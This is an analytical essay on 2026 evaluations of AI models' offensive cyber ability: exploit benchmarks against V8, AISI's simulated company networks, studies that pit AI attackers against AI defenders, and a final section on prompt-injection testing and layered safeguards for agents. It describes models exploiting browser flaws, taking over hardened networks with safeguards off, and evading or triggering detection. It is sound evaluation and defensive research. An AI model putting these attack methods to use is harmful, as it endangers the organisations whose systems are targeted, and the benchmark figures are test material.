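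The two benchmarks give very different success rates for the same model against protected V8. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 flaws (44%) in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym, partly because it never attempted most of the ExploitGym tasks with protections on. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley also gave it the patch and three tries of up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one tool call. Many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws come from automated crash reports, and such flaws are often hard to exploit. Describing the target as "V8 with the sandbox and address randomisation on" is therefore not enough to make scores comparable.

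Three more runs raised Mythos Preview's total further, to 21 flaws, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). In these runs, the test software reminded the model of its remaining turns or urged it to continue. Those prompts didn't obviously help, since the three runs alone produced 16 successes. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw when Lee and Brumley let it use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

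An ExploitBench success still falls short of an attack on a user. Lee and Brumley didn't test whether an exploit would work on a slightly different version of the browser or could avoid security software afterwards. Their targets also lacked the browser's outer sandbox.

### The 100% score and the fresh flaws

ExploitBench didn't stay difficult for long. When GPT-5.6 Sol came out, OpenAI said it was competitive with Mythos Preview on the benchmark and used about a third as many output tokens. By September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol scored 78.5% and Astra scored 100%.

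These percentages are average scores over the 41 flaws, not shares of flaws exploited. OpenAI gives a model five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt runs the attacker's code, the flaw counts as 100%; otherwise it counts as the share of the 16 flags that the model earned. A model that earned eight flags on every flaw would get 50% without a working exploit, so Sol's 78.5% can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41. A perfect score is easier to interpret because it requires code execution on every flaw. Astra achieved this even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested.

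But OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, because Astra might have learned about these flaws in training. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. Astra then recalled a different published flaw, from 2024, and used it to run its code, and ExploitBench gave it full credit.

To guard against memorisation, Lee and Brumley's grader runs each exploit several times with memory arranged differently, so an exploit with copied addresses fails. In May, this check denied credit to 429 submissions with fixed addresses. It can't catch a model that remembers a different flaw and builds a new exploit for it, which is the kind of success ExploitGym's judge is meant to reject. Recalling old flaws is useful against an outdated browser but much less useful against one with current updates, so the 100% is weaker evidence about hardened targets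 than it looks.

OpenAI responded by building a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The flaws come from 13 stable releases of Chrome, and the targets include official Chrome releases for Linux as well as V8. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to the benchmark's 300-turn limit and reports that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

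Memorisation may not explain the whole fall from 100% to 39%, because the scoring also seems to have changed. The new figures are rates of code execution, with no mention of credit for partial progress. The older score took the best of five attempts, whereas the new one must be an average over repeated attempts or over different targets, since 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8 flaws. Some of the new flaws may also not allow code execution at all, in which case no model could reach 100%. The fall shows that the old score poorly predicted performance on new flaws, but not how much of that score came from memory.

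The comparison between Astra and Sol is more reliable because both faced the same new flaws. Astra's score was 3.4 times Sol's, even using the more generous 11.5%. On the old set it was only 1.3 times Sol's, partly because Astra could score no higher. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which suggests that its success on the new set did not come only from following the patches.

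OpenAI also ran a revised version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks and no internet access. It reports 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol, without separate scores for protections off and on. If OpenAI used the benchmark's default, which Cheng and colleagues describe as protections off, Astra solved roughly 368 tasks without protections. At Mythos Preview's retention ratio, it would solve about 106 of those with protections on. I would not put much weight on that estimate, because the ratio was higher for each stronger model in May. Rerunning the solved tasks with protections on would measure the number directly.

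### FrontierCyber and real systems

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes challenges in which the model must find flaws itself, unlike ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which start from a known flaw. The challenges use real phones, routers, databases and online services, with no planted flaws and no hints about where to look. For example, the model might have to read a phone's contacts while controlling only a web page open in the phone's browser. Irregular keeps the system's normal defences on where the test environment supports them.

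Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular reports that the biggest improvement was on Easy challenges, where the success rate rose from 14% to 63%. The rate rose from 15% to 30% on Medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved any Elite challenges.

The grades don't isolate the effect of defence, because Irregular predicts difficulty from many things, including the programming language, how closely other researchers have examined the code, and the strength of the protections.

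FrontierCyber also has no condition with the protections off. Astra failed 140 challenges. The protections may have stopped it, it may have missed a flaw, or there may have been no usable flaw. Irregular hides markers in some systems to detect partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If a model that should be confined to the browser mentions that name, it has probably obtained information it shouldn't have. Such markers can show that a model got past one barrier even if it never reached the goal.

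Successes need to be reported with the same care. Astra's browser exploit counted as a solved challenge, but the content sandbox was disabled, so the exploit was only part of what an attacker would need. Its attack on a widely used open-source database went further, because it would let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands with the database's privileges. The attack worked on the latest release available at the time.

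Scores also change as Irregular updates the benchmark. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported 19 successes out of 197 (10%) for Sol in an earlier round, compared with 15% in the later round. Irregular warns against comparing models across versions of the benchmark, or even on the same version at different times, because flaws become public and vendors patch them.

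One of Sol's successes shows how quickly this can happen. Its task was to break out of a sandboxed program that runs other people's code. In the program's public source code, Sol noticed a fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version didn't have the fix yet, and Sol worked out how to exploit the flaw, finishing about five hours after the fix was added. Users couldn't install a release with the fix until four days later. The target had every available update, but it would probably have been harder to break an hour earlier, when there was no fix to read.

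## Simulated company networks, undefended and hardened

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine exploits with the other steps of an attack on a whole network. AISI started 2026 with two undefended ranges and finished the year with a hardened one. The ranges differed in too many other ways for their results to measure how well hardening protects against an AI attacker.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

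The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network, from the first survey of its machines to a full takeover. In April, AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack's 32 steps. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put the figure at 14 hours, so these estimates are only a rough guide to difficulty.

The paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The best single run completed 22 steps (69%), but these represent only about 6 of the 14 expert hours (43%) because the remaining steps are slower. Step counts can therefore overstate how close a model is to success.

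Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts in April, as good as that best run, and took over the whole network in three of the attempts. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap.

The Last Ones had no defenders, so there was no penalty for actions that would normally trigger an alert. On a monitored network, an intruder has to trade speed against secrecy. A quick scan of every machine saves hours but may give the intruder away, while a slow one leaves more time for somebody to find them by chance. Scores on The Last Ones therefore don't distinguish a successful run that a competent security team would have stopped within minutes from one that would have gone unnoticed.

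This is why AISI drew no conclusion about how Mythos Preview would do against well-defended systems. It concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it network access.

The second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The most recent models in AISI's paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past the third step. Mythos Preview didn't complete the range in April either, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure was poor evidence of how it would do against industrial equipment.

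AISI then received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With only ten runs, chance could explain the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones, but together with the first successes on Cooling Tower, it probably reflects a real improvement. A result for "Mythos Preview" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator identifies the checkpoint.

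GPT-5.5 was close behind the first checkpoint. AISI initially reported that the model had solved The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The figure in the May post was 3 of 10.

### The protections in Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-security agency, helped review the design. The range represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security lists its main protections:

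- The network has three separate Active Directory forests, for corporate systems, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is its outermost unit of control. An intruder who becomes an administrator in one forest doesn't automatically control another.
- Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. This keeps their passwords off ordinary machines, which are easier to break into.
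- Machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them. Signing lets the receiving machine detect a forged or altered message, and encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading it.
- Staff accounts use single sign-on, so the company can enforce its login rules in one place.
- Endpoint protection runs on the machines and can automatically block malicious software.

The first four are hardening and the last is automated blocking. In April, AISI had said its future ranges would include active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has software on its machines but nobody to respond to incidents.

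Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy also has no deliberately planted route, and the NCSC's review of the design found no complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The designers of The Last Ones planned its chain of 32 steps themselves, so they knew that a complete attack was possible. Nobody could be certain that Zero Energy was solvable until the first success, so if every model had failed, AISI would have had trouble telling a strong defence from an impossible task.

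Designers also find it harder to give partial credit without a planned route, because they don't know which steps an attacker will take. But this kind of range is closer to a real attack, in which the intruder doesn't know whether a way in exists.

### Twenty-three successes in a row

The models started on a virtual machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. They could connect to the network but had no login details for it. Their goal was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research domain's built-in Administrator account, which would give an attacker control of the domain's Windows systems. AISI told the models this goal but gave them no hints about how to reach it and no internet access.

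| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reported that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. If this run counted as a failure, the model's success rate would still be 92%.

The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The headline gives the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long.

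The models did a good deal of original research, forming hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. According to Help Net Security, AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. The range may be part of the explanation, because a model has less need to invent anything when designers have planted a route it can find and follow. But Sol failed on the same range, so the Astra models must have been better at something that mattered there.

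The comparison between these three models is the most reliable part of the evidence, because they all attacked the same network. Success on Zero Energy rose from 0% for Sol to 100% for the next model tested, so the success rate can't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 36% of the time and 39% of the money that GPT-6 Astra did, but these figures depend on OpenAI's server speed and prices as well as the models' skill.

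### Which way the caveats push the result

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AISI, 2026) warns that the success rate is higher than a customer of the public models should expect, because the models' safeguards were off. This doesn't inflate the estimate of what the models themselves can do. The distinction will also matter less once open-weight models catch up, because people who run a model on their own computers can usually remove its safeguards. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open models are four to six months behind the frontier.

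The lack of a security team also made the attack easier. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted nearly two days, which would have given a team plenty of time to notice it. According to Diario TI, Haigh thinks attacks like these would be detectable, but that detection only helps if defenders react in time. The models had little reason to hide, so the runs don't show how quietly they could have worked. Tests with live defenders give better evidence on that.

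AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they didn't work well on a range whose machines were already virtual. Credential Guard isolates login secrets in memory so that an intruder who takes over one machine can't simply copy them and move on to the next. Turning it off can only have helped the attacker, but it would have made little difference to an attack that never relied on secrets held in memory.

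The range's patches dated from before September 2026, so the machines were at least two months behind when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked them in mid-November. The missing patches probably gave GPT-6 Astra only a small advantage. Its training data ended before June and it had no internet access during the test, so it would have had to discover for itself the flaws that vendors had fixed in the autumn. GPT-6.2 Astra may have had more recent training data.

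The router error is a more serious problem. AISI meant the models to begin outside the protected part of the network and break into an outward-facing machine first. A misconfigured router instead let them disguise their connections as coming from inside and reach internal services directly, so the test skipped most of the work of getting in. The models still had no passwords, but Mathur reported that AISI describes the starting position as "assumed compromise".

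The result is still worth considering despite the misconfigured router, because real networks have them too and AISI missed this one in its own review. On a range with no planted route, an attacker can only succeed through something the designers overlooked, so it is hard to distinguish a legitimate attack from a fault in the test. But anyone using the result to estimate the risk from an outsider still needs an estimate for the missing first stage.

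The network's small size could make it easier or harder to attack than a large company's. A model has fewer machines to search and fewer chances to get lost. Zero Energy also has no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on for logins and security tools. On the other hand, it has no real users who might reuse a password, and no old, half-forgotten systems that are easy to break into. It's unclear which effect is larger.

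The test also stopped at the administrator's password hash. A real attacker would want to steal the research or shut the company down, and AISI measured neither. Control of the research domain would make both much easier, so stopping at the hash probably overstates success only slightly. But a large theft of data takes time and might be the first thing a security team notices.

Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack might be. The models had no internet access, while a real attacker could look up documentation or download extra tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI considers the result a floor because there is room for better software and bigger budgets, and because it saw the models do original research.

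A larger budget could make the Astra models faster or help them against a harder network, but it can't raise their 100% success rate on Zero Energy. The budget matters more for Sol, whose failures might partly reflect the limits of the test. Larger budgets had clearly improved scores on The Last Ones, and AISI has since published further evidence that budget caps affect measured ability.

### The NCSC's reading

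Haigh responded to the results in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. But the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

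Haigh also pointed out that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. AISI made the attack easier in many ways, and for a company that patches within days, turns on every Windows protection and has staff watching the network, most of these caveats mean that the result overstates the danger. But many organisations do none of these things. A company with patches from last summer and nobody reading the alerts shares two of Zero Energy's weaknesses, and may have no separate workstation for its administrators either.

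The NCSC based this judgement on the security practices it commonly sees, not on a survey that ran the same attack against real companies. The judgement supports the claim that some networks are at risk, but it can't be used to estimate what share. The attacker's starting position also matters, because a badly protected company may still be hard to attack if an outsider can't find a way to connect to its internal systems.

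Much of Haigh's advice concerns this first stage. Organisations should take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, patch the rest within hours, and disconnect old systems they can't patch or monitor. These measures may well work against AI attackers, but Zero Energy provides little evidence about them, because the router error let the models bypass the outward-facing machines.

Haigh also recommended treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The test supports this fairly well. An organisation may have accepted a weakness because exploiting it would take a skilled person several days, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. That price doesn't include getting access to a model without safeguards, which may be the harder part for now.

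### Why April and December are not a controlled comparison

Mythos Preview took over an undefended network in 30% of attempts in April, and the Astra models took over a hardened one in every attempt in the autumn. The obvious explanation for the higher rate is that the Astra models are stronger, but the ranges also differ in several ways besides their defences. Plotting these rates against defence level would make hardening appear to help the attacker.

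| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route | A planned chain of 32 steps | No planted route |
| Network | A small corporate network | A small network with three separate forests |
| Starting position | Access to the network already gained | No login details, but accidental access to internal services |
| Goal | Take over the whole network | Recover one administrator's password hash |
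| Protections | Few | Strict access controls, protected traffic, endpoint protection |
| Security team | None | None |
| Models tested | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and earlier models | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |

Some of these differences make Zero Energy harder and others make it easier. A model has to find its own route to a greater extent than on The Last Ones. But it can stop once it has a single password hash, while a model on The Last Ones has to complete the whole chain. The published success rates aren't enough to work out how much each difference contributed.

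The models don't link the ranges either. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the results show the Astra models to be far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That is probably true, but the results don't show it, because Mythos Preview's results come from The Last Ones and AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy. AISI's statement that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April is better supported, because the Astra models succeeded on a network where Sol, a model from July, failed.

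AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of Zero Energy's network and test two starting positions, one outside and one inside. If AISI keeps everything else the same, the tests will measure how much the first foothold matters and partly make up for the router error, but they won't measure the effect of hardening.

For that, AISI would have to run the same model on Zero Energy with protections removed, first one at a time and then together. The Astra models already succeed every time, so removing a protection could make them faster or cheaper but couldn't raise their success rate. If AISI measured only success or failure, Sol would be more informative, since it fails against the full set. If it began to succeed once the traffic was unsigned, for example, AISI would know that signing had been stopping it.

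Adding protections would suit the Astra models better. AISI could apply the missing patches, correct the router and find hardware on which Credential Guard works, then rerun the attack after each change. This kind of test is possible because the range's designers had to leave out several ordinary protections.

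## Networks with defenders who detect and respond

Adding the missing protections would make Zero Energy harder to break into, but without a security team on the network, an attacker could still work undisturbed for days. Active defenders limit that time. Noisy actions can reveal the attacker to them, and they can change the target during the attack.

A success rate doesn't show how any of this played out. A test with defenders needs four more measures:

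- Time to detection runs from the attacker's first action to the defender's first alert or response.
- Time to containment runs from detection until the attacker can make no further progress.
- Progress before detection is how many steps, machines or files the attacker had reached by then. An intruder whom the defenders notice only after the customer database has gone has already done most of the damage.
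- Service kept running is the share of legitimate work that users can still do while the attack and the defence are going on.

The attacker's deadline depends on how long defenders take to detect and contain the attack. If an attack takes time *A*, detection takes *D* and containment takes *C*, the attacker succeeds when *A* < *D* + *C*. A four-hour attack fails against a team that detects it after 30 minutes and contains it an hour later. The same attack succeeds if the team detects it after 30 minutes but doesn't contain it until the next day.

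The three times depend on each other, though. An attacker who works faster usually makes more noise, which shortens *D*, and a defender who changes passwords lengthens *A*. A tester therefore can't work out who would have won by combining *A* from an undefended range with *D* and *C* from some other exercise.

Detection time also depends on the defender's tools. When AISI ran an AI agent in a test copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity. A company that relied on that product alone would never have detected the agent or begun to respond.

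### Small networks with AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the same networks with and without defenders. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that the security company Alias Robotics developed for customers who want to run it on their own computers.

The first comparisons used two simulated networks, one with 6 machines (hosts) and one with 30. Each host held one flag, and the attacker had an hour. The defenders either protected a single host, ran a separate agent on every host, or used one agent with full control of all the hosts.

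| Defence | Flags taken, 6 hosts | Flags taken, 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One host defended | 4 | 18–21 |
| A separate agent on every host | 0 | 0 |
| One agent controlling every host | 0 | 0 |

Defending one host slowed the attacker but did not stop it. The smaller network had two web servers with the same flaw. The defender secured one of them, so the attacker came in through the other and took the flags from all four databases behind it. The attacker took the first flag after 38 or 53 minutes, depending on the defender model, compared with 29 minutes on the undefended network.

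The larger network had ten web servers with the same flaw, so securing one of them mattered even less. Placing the defender on a database made no difference, because the attacker never reached the databases. In one run the attacker took 21 flags, one more than with no defence, so differences of a flag or two may be due to chance.

The best result for a single defender on this network, 18 flags, was accidental. The defender set up its firewall in the wrong order and cut everyone, including itself, off from the web server. This also protected one employee's machine that the attacker would have reached through the server.

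### What the zeros measure

With every host defended, the attacker took no flags. On the 30-host network, this was because the defenders had applied blanket firewall rules that made every server unreachable. Such rules also shut out customers and employees, and disconnecting the network would have produced the same score.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published example instructions that told the defender to keep services available and not to break them. Evidently this wasn't enough, since the agent controlling every host used firewall rules that blocked traffic by default on the 6-host network too. The researchers counted flags on both networks but didn't measure how much legitimate traffic still got through.

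The zeros are also little evidence about detection and response. The defenders finished their first round of hardening within 3 to 15 minutes, while the attacker on the undefended networks needed 22 or 29 minutes to take its first flag, so the defenders had mostly won before there was much to respond to. To separate the effect of hardening from that of active defence, a tester could add a third condition in which the defender hardens the network and then leaves before the attack starts. Any further drop in the attacker's score when the defender stays would be due to active defence.

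Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report one result for each combination of network, defence and defender model, and mention no repeats. At the usual 5% level, a single failure is compatible with a chance of success of up to 95%. All eight combinations of two networks, two ways of defending every host and two defender models scored zero. If we treat these as eight tries at the same task, the limit falls to about 31%.

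As long as the servers stayed unreachable, more runs would probably produce more zeros, at least on the 30-host network, which would make the figure more certain but not more useful.

### Two larger networks

The same study also used two professional training ranges from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. The first, with about 20 hosts, represents a technology company. The second, with about 15, represents a healthcare provider and a government agency, each behind its own firewalls.

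The defenders had plans of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools, and they started 30 minutes before the attacker. An established security team would have these advantages and more time to prepare. But because of the head start, the results combine the effects of hardening and response, and they don't cover an intruder who is already inside when the defenders arrive.

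| Network | Defender | Hosts taken | Length of attack | Time to detection | Time to containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 of 13 found | 4 h 11 min | – | – |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 9 min | About 2 h | Never |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 | 4 h 45 min | About 20 min | Never |
| Two organisations | None | 16 | About 48 h in total | – | – |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 h 53 min | 32 min | 16 min |
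| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 h 39 min | Never | Never |

The attacker beat both defenders on the company network. Opus 4.6 changed all the domain's passwords but left the default logins on the monitoring tools. The attacker got into those tools and found a new administrator password in the logs. The attack still took about three times as long as it had without a defender. The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker much sooner, but it left the old passwords in place and locked itself out of its machine in the fourth hour.

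The fall from 11 hosts to 6 is less impressive given that the attacker also took only 6 in an earlier undefended session. Workstations had crashed during that session, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the defender, but it shows how much two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to defence.

The two zeros on the other network have different explanations. Opus 4.6, as the defender, detected the attacker's scans after 32 minutes and blocked the attacker 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in. This is the study's best evidence for active defence, although the defender left some gaps. For example, its firewall rules would have disappeared if the machines had restarted.

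The alias2-mini defender never detected the attack. It monitored the wrong part of the network and put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls. The zero result was due to hardening already in the range before the defender was added, because strong passwords and limits on login attempts kept the attacker out.

Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take all 16 hosts. The first session lasted 4 hours 10 minutes and ended with only 3 hosts, so the fair comparison for a defended run of 4 hours 39 minutes is roughly 3 hosts against 0, rather than 16 against 0. The researchers ended both defended runs because the attacker had stopped making progress, so a longer run might not have changed the result. However, undefended sessions had also stalled before a later one succeeded.

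In a June follow-up, *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 more defended attacks on the same two ranges. They told the attacker to imitate one of five known hacking groups, and tried each group once against each defender on each range. All 10 attacks on the company network succeeded. None of the 10 attacks on the two organisations succeeded while a defender was active, but in one case the attacker took 2 hosts after the defender's session had ended.

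On the company network, the attacker took an average of 4.6 hosts when Opus 4.6 defended and 9.8 when alias2-mini did, so the better defender limited the damage without preventing it. Early detection didn't predict the outcome. The fastest detection, at 8 minutes, came in a run where the attacker later took all 12 hosts. Balassone and colleagues concluded that the network's layout, which is a matter of hardening, determined who won. They also concluded that the most useful thing a defender did was another hardening step, changing the preset passwords on security tools beforehand.

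That conclusion is plausible, but the follow-up had no undefended runs, and its attacks lasted about five and a half hours on a network that had previously taken 48 hours to take over. The ten defended results may be partly due to the attacker running out of time.

In an early experiment for the April study, the attacker found the defender's instructions, which contained the administrator passwords, on a computer that both agents used. A tester who looked only at the score would have recorded a successful attack on a defended network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then moved the agents to separate machines.

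### Who ran the study

Most of the April study's authors work at Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the software that ran both sides' agents. Three others work at CYBER RANGES. The authors declared no competing interests, but both companies benefit if AI defenders look effective.

In its press release *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026), Alias Robotics advertised a drop in attacker success "from 100% to 0%" alongside its products. That figure is accurate for the 6-host network and the two organisations, but not for the company network, where the attacker won every time.

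The study's summary gives a range of 0–55% for attacker success under defence. The upper figure matches the results for Opus 4.6, against which the attacker took 6 hosts, compared with 11 when there was no defender. The range leaves out the alias2-mini run in which the attacker took all 11 again, and the runs with one defended host, in which it took 60–70% of the flags. To their credit, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report all of these results in detail, including their own model's failures.

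### Counting service as well as security

An earlier study from the same company, *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), measured whether machines' services kept working, which the flag counts leave out. Two teams of AI agents played 23 matches of an attack-and-defence contest. Each team received an identical vulnerable machine and had 15 minutes to protect its own and break into the other team's. Claude Sonnet 4 ran the attacking and defending agents on both sides. The contest platform checked the services throughout each match and deducted points if they stopped working.

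The 23 matches gave 46 team results:

| Result | Teams | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% | 17–43% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40–68% |
| Patched a flaw and kept full service | 11 | 23.9% | 14–38% |
| Did both and kept the other team out | 7 | 15.2% | 8–28% |

If patching a flaw counts as a successful defence, the defenders did almost twice as well as the attackers. If they must also keep the service running, more than half of those successes no longer count. In one match, both teams patched a flaw and neither broke in, which would count as a perfect defence on both sides if the test recorded only intrusions. But the teams scored 0 and 50 out of 200 for availability.

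Teams sometimes lost service for reasons other than patching. In the published match results, 14 of the 21 teams that patched nothing kept full availability (67%), compared with 11 of the 25 that patched something (44%), though the difference could be chance. Balassone and colleagues also saw defending agents lose points for changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

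The study found no significant difference between attack and defence under the stricter definitions, but this doesn't show that the two are equally hard. With 46 results, the gap between breaking in and patching with full service could be anywhere from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. People also had to redirect the agents at times, and 15 minutes is too short for many attacks. The choice of definition would probably also affect results on a company network, though the percentages themselves wouldn't apply there.

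A defended result should therefore count only if the tester also measured legitimate service. The tester can run simulated customers and employees throughout the attack and record how many of their logins, purchases and messages go through. The tester can also set a minimum, such as 95% of normal service, and count a defence as successful only if it keeps the attacker out and keeps service above that minimum. By any such standard, the defences behind the zeros on the 30-host network would have failed.

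Exercises for human teams already do something similar. At NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026, a map showed whether each country's simulated power grid was running (The Irish Times, *‘There is real pressure’*, 2026). One of Ireland's two teams lost its grid for 10 or 15 minutes and then recovered it. Measuring downtime distinguishes this from a week-long outage, but counting successful intrusions might not.

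### How well models avoid detection

The attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* was easy to notice. Although instructed to work quietly, it set off 4,157 alerts on the two-organisation network before the Opus defender reacted. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their results probably overstate how well the defenders would detect a real intruder.

Liu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in AgentCyberRange, where some networks have an AI defender that reacts to failed logins and noisy scans. The attacking agents repeatedly touched decoys and left warnings in the logs. GPT-5.5 still completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks, but this figure covers all eight ranges, so it doesn't isolate the defender's effect.

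Newer models are much better at attacking, but there is less evidence that they are better at evading detection. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the evasion score from Irregular rose only from 51% to 52%, while the average success rate on longer tests of whole attacks rose from 27% to 59%.

The evasion scores are based on few tasks. Irregular's set of short challenges has 22, covering three skills, and Astra solved 20 of them at least once. It had a perfect average in the two skills other than evasion, so both challenges it never solved must have been evasion tasks. A score of 52% on such a set suggests that a rise in overall attack scores can't replace a measurement of stealth, but it isn't the chance of going unnoticed in a company with a security team.

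In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, the think tank IAPS expects AI-run attacks to become far harder to detect than conventional ones. The noisy agents of early 2026 don't refute this forecast, which is about later systems. Evaluators could test it by reporting how long the same defender takes to detect each new model.

### Human defenders and fixed opponents

In June, RAND researchers Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that evaluations should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They had given Claude models a set of capture-the-flag challenges from an earlier RAND study. People working with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones in eight hours. The newer models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers also argued that tests of attack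 alone leave out the help AI gives defenders.

They acknowledge that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. AI defenders reduce the cost. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a single agent defended all 30 hosts for $1.31 in model fees, excluding the cost of building the range. How closely an AI defender resembles a human team is a separate question.

There is still little evidence from tests with human defenders. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*, reported that defenders at the Standoff exercise in October spent eight hours facing hackers who had AI assistants. Because people led the attacks, the exercise can't show what a model would achieve on its own against such a team.

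The dependence on skill is harder to remove. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in using AI on both sides, because the defender improves along with the attacker and the test stays difficult. But this makes the score a poor measure of progress. If both sides improve at the same rate, attacker success might stay at 40% for years, while the attacker becomes far more dangerous to a company that still has last year's defences. An evaluator can deal with this by keeping one defender model and its instructions unchanged from test to test, and also testing against a current defender. Human teams are harder to keep fixed, because they learn from the attacks they see.

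## AI agents as targets, with and without safeguards

In the tests on networks, the AI was the attacker and the tester had to choose how capable the defenders were. When an AI agent is the target, the tester has to choose how capable the attacker is, and this choice can change the result as much as the agent's safeguards do.

The most detailed public results concern prompt injection through the web pages, emails and files that an agent reads. Anthropic publishes them in its system cards, which describe its tests of each new model. When VentureBeat compared the disclosures of four large AI companies in 2026, only Anthropic had published attack success rates for several kinds of task and for repeated attempts. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a company testing its own products, although an outside firm, Gray Swan, supplied many of the attacks.

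### The layers around a model

An injected instruction may have to get past several layers before it does any harm:

- The bare model has its training and nothing else. The system cards call this condition "without safeguards".
- Probes are small detectors that use the model's internal representations. They inspect incoming material before the model acts on it, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction.
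- An action classifier blocks dangerous tool calls on their way out. Anthropic's name for probes and this classifier together is auto mode.
- Platform restrictions limit which add-ons the agent can load, which files and accounts it can reach, and where it can send data.

The label "without safeguards" is slightly misleading because the model still has its training against injected instructions. On the illustrative scale, a bare model with broad permissions falls between levels 0 and 1.

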